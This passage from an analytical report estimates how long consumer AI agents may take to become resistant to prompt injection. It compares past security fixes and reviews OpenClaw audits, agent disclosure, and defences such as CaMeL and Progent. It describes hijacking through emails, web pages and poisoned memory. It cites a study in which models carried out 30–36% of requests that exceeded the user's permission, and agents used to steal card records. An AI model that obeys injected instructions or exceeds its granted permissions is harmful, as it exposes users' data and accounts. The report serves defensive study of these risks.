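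Inviting security reports also creates work for maintainers. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw site, Steinberger counts 1,309 reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Some of the rejected reports listed the agent's ability to run commands, which is its intended function, as a flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January because of invalid reports.

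The maintainers themselves decided which reports were valid, so the rejected ones weren't necessarily false alarms. But they accepted more than 500 in less than four months, which is a lot of acknowledged flaws for a program that people trust with their mail and files.

### OpenClaw's outside audit

The security firm Trail of Bits then audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's September report. The maintainers fixed every flaw that needed action.

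Several of the flaws involved permissions. In some cases the program dropped a restriction as a request passed through several steps. In others it checked permission for one thing and then acted on another, or let a long task continue after the user had withdrawn its access. In their April guidance, the six agencies had warned against relying on old permission checks. These flaws are ordinary software bugs. Fixing them doesn't stop a malicious email from deceiving a model, but it makes the user's limits more likely to hold when that happens.

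The audit was not fully independent. It was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme to find and repair flaws in free software, and OpenAI also supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger, who runs a team there. But Trail of Bits had no obvious reason to hide flaws. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. OpenAI says engineers check the findings before they reach a project's maintainers, which should spare maintainers the false alarms that bounties attract.

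A code audit also can't make up for an unsafe default. OpenClaw 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), another machine-written summary, this time of an article in The Register. The users who most need the sandbox are probably the least likely to look for the setting.

Steinberger argues that critics often test OpenClaw in ways it wasn't designed for. In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger objects that they gave the agents wide access with the guardrails off, and says OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent. His objection is fair for tests in which strangers give an agent orders, but it doesn't address indirect prompt injection, because a stranger's email can reach an agent that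 only one person uses.

### Employers

Employers have reacted faster than most regulators. In February 2026 Wired reported that companies were restricting OpenClaw, and that a Meta executive had told staff to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The research firm Gartner had advised companies in December 2025 to block AI browsers for now.

A ban is hard to enforce when the agent runs in someone else's data centre. An employee can connect Muse to a work service by giving it an API key, a code that lets one program use another. Columbus points out that security tools that check only for OAuth grants, the usual way of linking accounts, would miss this. Meta's launch documents describe no console where an employer could see what Muse can access. Columbus connected Muse to a spreadsheet in a personal Google account, and Muse wrote a row of data in nine seconds. The test didn't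 try to bypass an employer's controls, so it shows how easily an employee could connect Muse but not how often employees do so secretly. Only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting AI that staff use without permission, according to IBM figures that Help Net Security cites.

Business customers can ask for better security before they buy, and some have got it. Steinberger credits Nvidia, Microsoft, Atlassian and Tencent with helping to secure OpenClaw, and Tencent supplied full-time maintainers. Consumers benefit when this work makes the shared code safer. But Steinberger says most of the hardening deals with threats to agents used by several people, which most users never face. Business demand can therefore direct effort away from the private user's main problem, which is the agent reading malicious content.

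Stricter screening protects users, but it also creates more work for maintainers. After criminals filled OpenClaw's skill catalogue with malicious skills, the maintainers rebuilt its screening. In one month they closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the system had wrongly flagged. OpenClaw is a volunteer project, so it has to find people to handle these complaints.

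### App stores and websites

Apple could in principle do for agents what browser makers did for encryption, because an iPhone app reaches most users only through its store. So far its rules concern privacy more than hijacking. Since November 2025 they have required apps to disclose when they share personal data with third parties, including outside AI providers, and to get permission first. Users would learn that an app sends their mail to another company's model, but not whether a malicious email could control that model. The rule also seems to have little effect on Muse, since Meta supplies both the app and the model. OpenClaw doesn't need an app store, because people can install it directly on a computer.

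A website must recognise an agent before it can refuse to serve it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Seven published stable identifying labels and internet addresses that a site could check. Six presented themselves as the ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website use a published key to confirm where they came from.

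Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it shopped on Amazon, then sued in November 2025. Perplexity's general position is that an assistant acting for a user should be treated like a human helper. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against Comet's use of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, finding strong evidence that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Later that month an appeals court put the order on hold.

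If courts decide that an agent needs the website's permission as well as the user's, large sites can set conditions. They could require agents to identify themselves, which would help banks and shops investigate disputed orders. They could also require proof that the user approved each purchase. But Amazon has its own shopping assistant and sells ads shown to people who browse its pages, so it would benefit from keeping a rival's agent out even if that agent were secure.

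Blocking an agent also does little to protect it from hidden instructions it reads elsewhere. If a malicious page hijacks an agent that Amazon has blocked, the attacker can't use it to shop at Amazon but may still have access to the user's mailbox. Identifying agents helps more with tracing harm and limiting where a hijacked agent can act than with preventing the hijacking.

### Can buyers check security claims?

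Makers now advertise security. Meta published a long technical account of Muse's defences on the day it launched, OpenAI did something similar for dots, and Anthropic publishes attack success rates. This effort suggests that they think customers care about security. It is harder to know whether safer products sell better, because buyers need comparable evidence from every maker to choose on safety, and most makers have published very little.

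The AI Agent Index looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as sandboxing, internal test results and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Business products had the largest gaps, but almost half the items (66 of 136) were also missing for the 17 chat and browser agents, which are closer to what consumers use.

| Published information | Agents, out of 30 |
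|---|---|
| Bug bounty or a way to report flaws | 18 |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of capability tests | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection (consumer agents) | 7 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| Safety document specific to the agent | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Agent makers were more willing to invite reports of flaws than to publish their own test results. A reporting programme is easy to announce and doesn't reveal how many attacks succeed. Published test results can embarrass a company, especially if its rivals publish none.

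Companies differed widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only one with public information on all eight points. Comet was among the most autonomous agents in the index, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it and no third-party testing. A buyer could reasonably prefer the company that disclosed more, but this would reward openness rather than security. Researchers can find more to criticise in a product when its maker explains how it works.

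The index is limited evidence of how secure the agents were. The researchers read documents and tried some demonstrations, but did not test the agents. A blank entry means they found nothing public, so a company may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also predates Muse, dots and most of the test results published in 2026, so today's leading consumer agents may disclose more.

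More disclosure would help only if the figures were comparable. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers, acknowledges that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks and methods for testing against attackers. Buyers need results for the complete agent, because the same model can be fairly safe in a product that asks before sending anything and dangerous in one that doesn't. Testing only the underlying models would be simpler, since nearly all the indexed agents relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but it would miss that difference. An outside laboratory could attack each product with its normal settings, give every attacker the same number of attempts, and publish how often private data got out, so that shoppers could compare products without understanding prompt injection.

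## How well do the old cases predict how long agents will take?

Pressure on agent makers is still weak, but it was also weak for years in the older cases, and some of those flaws were eventually fixed. Fixing unencrypted browsing took about 13 years, and fixing macro viruses took 27. At the same pace, most users of consumer agents would get default protection against prompt injection somewhere between 2035 and 2050. This is a poor forecast, mainly because the older fixes already existed before they were widely adopted, while nobody has found a complete fix for prompt injection.

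### Repair times compared

For each case, the clock starts when somebody first publicly demonstrated the attack on a widely used product.

| Case | First demonstration | Remedy available | On by default for most users | Binding rule | Time to repair | Last force with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | December 1998 | 1998 for some databases; 2004 for MySQL | No clear date | None specific to the flaw | Unfinished after almost 28 years | Makers of web frameworks |
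| Unencrypted browsing | By 2004 | 1994; free from December 2015 | About 2017 | 2015, US federal sites only | About 13 years | Browser makers |
| Macro viruses | July 1995 | 1999 | July 2022 | None known | 27 years | Microsoft |
| Shared device passwords | 2012 | Before 2012 | No clear date | 2020 in California, 2024 in the UK, 2025 in the EU | Not known; 12 years to the UK ban | Lawmakers |
| US chip cards | Before 2002 | By 2002 | About the end of 2017, in six of ten stores | October 2015, by contract | More than 15 years | Card networks |
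| Consumer agents | September 2022 or early 2023 | Partial remedies only | Partial, in some products | December 2027 in the EU, for many products | About four years so far | None yet |

A forecast for agents could start from Goodside's 2022 attack on GPT-3, which was a direct injection, or from the 2023 attack on Bing Chat. The Bing Chat attack is the better starting point because it used a public product against the person using it, but the choice moves any forecast by only a year.

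Starting the clock at a different kind of event matters much more:

| Clock starts at | Unencrypted browsing | Macro viruses | Device passwords, to the UK ban | Consumer agents, by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 13 years | 27 years | 12 years | About 4 years |
| Mass adoption | About 20 years | About 30 years | About 9 years | Less than 3 months |
| First large loss | Unknown | 23 years | 7.5 years | Not started |

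Agents would get default protection in 2035 if they took as long as unencrypted browsing did, and in 2049 if they took as long as macros, counting from the 2022 demonstration. The dates would be about 2046 and 2056 counting from mass adoption in autumn 2026. Nobody has documented a large loss, so no forecast can start from the first one.

Most of the delay in the old cases came before anyone with enough power acted, and change was fairly quick afterwards. Microsoft announced its macro block in February 2022 and resumed it for good that July. After the card networks' 2015 deadline, the number of US locations accepting chip cards grew almost sevenfold in just over two years. So the old repair times mostly show how long companies could put off using a remedy they already had.

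### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because a language model has no equivalent of parameterised queries. Developers who expect one may trust a product that claims to stop prompt injection, when it can at most make attacks rarer or less harmful.

David C rejects the old remedy but still treats the history of SQL injection as a warning. In this account, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected themselves. It then took a decade of break-ins to produce better defaults. The peak came about 12 years after the attack was first publicly described. Agents have spread much faster than websites did, so a similar wave of attacks could come sooner.

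Narisetty, Kore and colleagues accept the comparison but draw a different lesson in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Programmers beat SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command in advance, not by getting better at recognising malicious text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so they argue that software outside the model must enforce the separation. One such design, CaMeL, keeps an agent's plan separate from the text the agent reads.

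Some newer designs are easier to install. CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent and uses nearly three times as many tokens. But developers can place Progent between an existing agent and its tools, where it checks each tool call against fixed rules. This could save years compared with repairing SQL injection, which required developers to find and rewrite unsafe commands in old programs one by one.

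Progent's developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo test tasks from 39.9% to 1.0%, but most of the evidence for such defenses comes from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, using a small open model as the agent. Progent cut the ordinary attacks' success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but an attacker who can adapt can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so the adaptive attack probably wasn't very good, or its lower success rate was due to chance.

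These designs also have gaps that matter to consumers. Narisetty and colleagues found that most of them control harmful actions well but handle leaks poorly. The designs also treat whatever the user types as trusted, although a user may paste in text written by a stranger.

The newer designs therefore weaken David C's argument about products but not about models. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write in *PIAtlas*, a survey of prompt injection attacks, that even the strongest of these guarantees do not remove the model's confusion, and they call the problem "not solvable, only containable". Containment can still count as a repair. Microsoft's 2022 block stopped most strangers' macros from running, though it did not make macros safe to run.

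Strict containment can also remove the reason for having an agent. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do, so it could not open the user's files to answer even an honest question unless the user stepped in.

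Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reject the comparison more completely. They argue that separating data from instructions can't show whether an email's claim is true. If they are right, payment scams are a better precedent than SQL injection. Scam losses fell after Britain's refund rule, but nobody expects scams to end, so they provide no basis for estimating how long agents will take to fix.

### What could make agents faster to repair

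Makers of hosted agents can update every user's copy at once. Meta fixed a flaw in Muse's Mac app within a day of the flaw becoming public, while many cameras never got an update. If researchers found a good defence against prompt injection, Meta and OpenAI could probably deliver it within weeks.

Only a few companies would have to act, since three of them supply the models for most agents. But Microsoft had even more control over Word, and still took 27 years to block macros from the internet by default. It then briefly withdrew the block because macros had stopped working at many companies that shared documents through cloud servers with outside addresses and had not told Office to trust those servers (Ducklin, 2022, *Office macro security*). An agent maker that tightened its default permissions would also break tasks that customers rely on.

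The industry recognised prompt injection early. Damianakis and Psounis note that OWASP has ranked it first in every edition of its list of top risks for language model applications since 2023. OWASP's first list for web applications came more than four years after the first article on SQL injection, and ranked injection sixth. Word was already in wide use when the Concept virus appeared, whereas agent makers knew about prompt injection before their products reached a mass market and launched them anyway.

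AI can also find flaws, as OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme showed, so makers can probably repair ordinary flaws much faster than they once did. It is less clear that automation helps against prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

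The number of possible attacks helps explain this. If a model's vocabulary has $|V| = 10^5$ tokens, the number of different texts that are 50 tokens long is

$$|V|^{50} = (10^5)^{50} = 10^{250}$$

No search can try every possible attack, and one that makes small changes to known attacks finds only similar ones. Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 attack texts from 20 public collections and labelled thousands of them by how they were built. Most combined several techniques drawn from a few basic mechanisms, so defenders have a manageable list of mechanisms to work through. But common tests covered only part of that list, and attackers in one public contest favoured mechanisms that those tests had neglected.

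### What could make agents slower to repair

The main reason to expect a longer wait is that there is no complete remedy, and each new feature gives attackers another way in. Constantin reports that in July 2026 four research teams broke agents in four ways within ten days, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory. An instruction stored there can affect later sessions, after the user has closed the email or web page it came from. Damianakis and Psounis consider such attacks familiar techniques delivered by a new route, so a defence aimed at the technique might still work.

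Users are also giving agents broader permissions. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) admits that he runs programming agents "practically as root", with almost complete control of the computer, and feels reassured each time nothing goes wrong. Consumers make a similar choice when they connect an agent to their whole mailbox.

Users also tend to grant permission vaguely. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets an agent handle one kind of request from a particular person, who later asks for something outside that permission. Three leading models carried out 29.9% to 36.2% of these later requests. When the agent had already handled some permitted requests, the rates fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for the other two. Agents may become safer as they learn a user's habits, unless an attacker shapes those early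 exchanges.

Central updates don't reach agents that people run themselves, such as the thousands of OpenClaw installations that Censys found exposed to the internet. When the maintainers fix a flaw, the fix protects only the owners who install it, and criminals can learn from it how to attack everyone else. Some of these installations will probably stay in use unfixed for years, as old cameras have.

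Attackers are automating too. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used agents to launch more than 100 attacks and compromise 27 organisations. Each scan cost about $25 (Constantin, 2026, *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*). If each attack took one scan, 100 attacks would have cost about $2,500, or less than half a cent per stolen record. Spain's data protection agency is investigating another reported breach, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*).

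In these cases agents attacked organisations, and nobody hijacked a consumer's agent. But the cases show that one person can now attempt many break-ins with little effort, which matters because a mass attack on consumer agents may need only one email that works.

There are also early signs that prompt injection itself is growing. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace the number would triple in a year, though three months is too short to establish a trend.

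Most of the reasons to expect a faster repair concern delivering a fix, so they apply only when a fix exists. Ordinary flaws in hosted agents should therefore take far less time to repair than the old cases did. Prompt injection has no remedy yet, so for agents with broad permissions there is no good reason yet to expect a wait shorter than 13 years.

### Why five cases are weak evidence

Only three of the five older cases have an end date. Suppose they and agents were all random draws from the same process. The chance that the next repair time falls between the shortest and longest of $n$ earlier ones is

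$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With $n=3$ this is 50%, so even under generous assumptions agents would be as likely to fall outside the old range as inside it.

The cases are also a biased sample. People remember them because they lasted long enough to cause famous disasters, while hardly anyone studies a flaw that its maker repaired in a month, so the typical repair looks slower than it is. Leaving out SQL injection because it has no end date makes repairs look faster, since it has already lasted longer than any finished case with a known starting date.

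The end dates also depend on what counts as protection. Check Point Research points out that macros were already technically "blocked by default" in Office before 2022, but users could enable them with one click. If a warning that users can click through counts, Microsoft fixed the flaw with Office 97, about two years after Concept, rather than 27. Unencrypted browsing took 13 years to fix if the end date is when most desktop browsing used HTTPS, but 22 if it is when Chrome began asking users for permission to open the remaining unencrypted sites. David C says SQL injection is now rare in websites, which suggests that much of the repair is done, but criminals used it to steal data through MOVEit in 2023.

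Fixing one flaw may not make people safer, because attackers can move to another. Proofpoint tracked 15 criminal groups that used ISO files, a type of container that could get documents past Microsoft's macro block. More than half had started using them after January 2022, around the time Microsoft announced the block. If agents became hard to hijack, criminals might go back to deceiving the agents' owners, so the date of the fix would not show whether total losses had fallen.

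### What experts have predicted

Few forecasts for agents have been published, and most look only a year ahead. In *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025), 22 researchers gave the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. About half named malicious code and about half named data theft. One, Yiming Zhang, guessed that damage would stay below $10 million by the end of 2025, but nobody has counted the losses, so the guess can't be checked. The group said almost nothing about defences. Jagielski took this to mean that they didn't expect a solution that year, and there wasn't one.

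Expert opinion has changed little since. In August 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier said, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026). Neither gave a date for a solution.

A small play-money prediction market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, put the chance of a leading open model that reliably resists both jailbreaks and prompt injection at 51% by January 2027 and 83% by January 2030. To count, the model would have to be about as hard to break as ordinary software such as Chrome, which people can break but only with difficulty. Progress at that pace would be much faster than in any of the old cases. But very little play money was at stake, and the odds seem to date from before 2026,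 so they deserve little weight. A resistant model would also need to reach most users' agents.

In January 2026 Willison predicted that developers would solve sandboxing within a year. That has only partly come true: Muse runs each user's agent in a closed environment, but OpenClaw 2.0 left its sandbox for untrusted code off by default. Willison also predicted a "Challenger disaster" for programming agents, perhaps a prompt injection that spreads from one computer to another, but admitted making a similar prediction every six months without it coming true. Those failed predictions are some evidence that large attacks are harder or less profitable than experts assumed, but they are weaker evidence about Muse, which did not exist when Willison made them.
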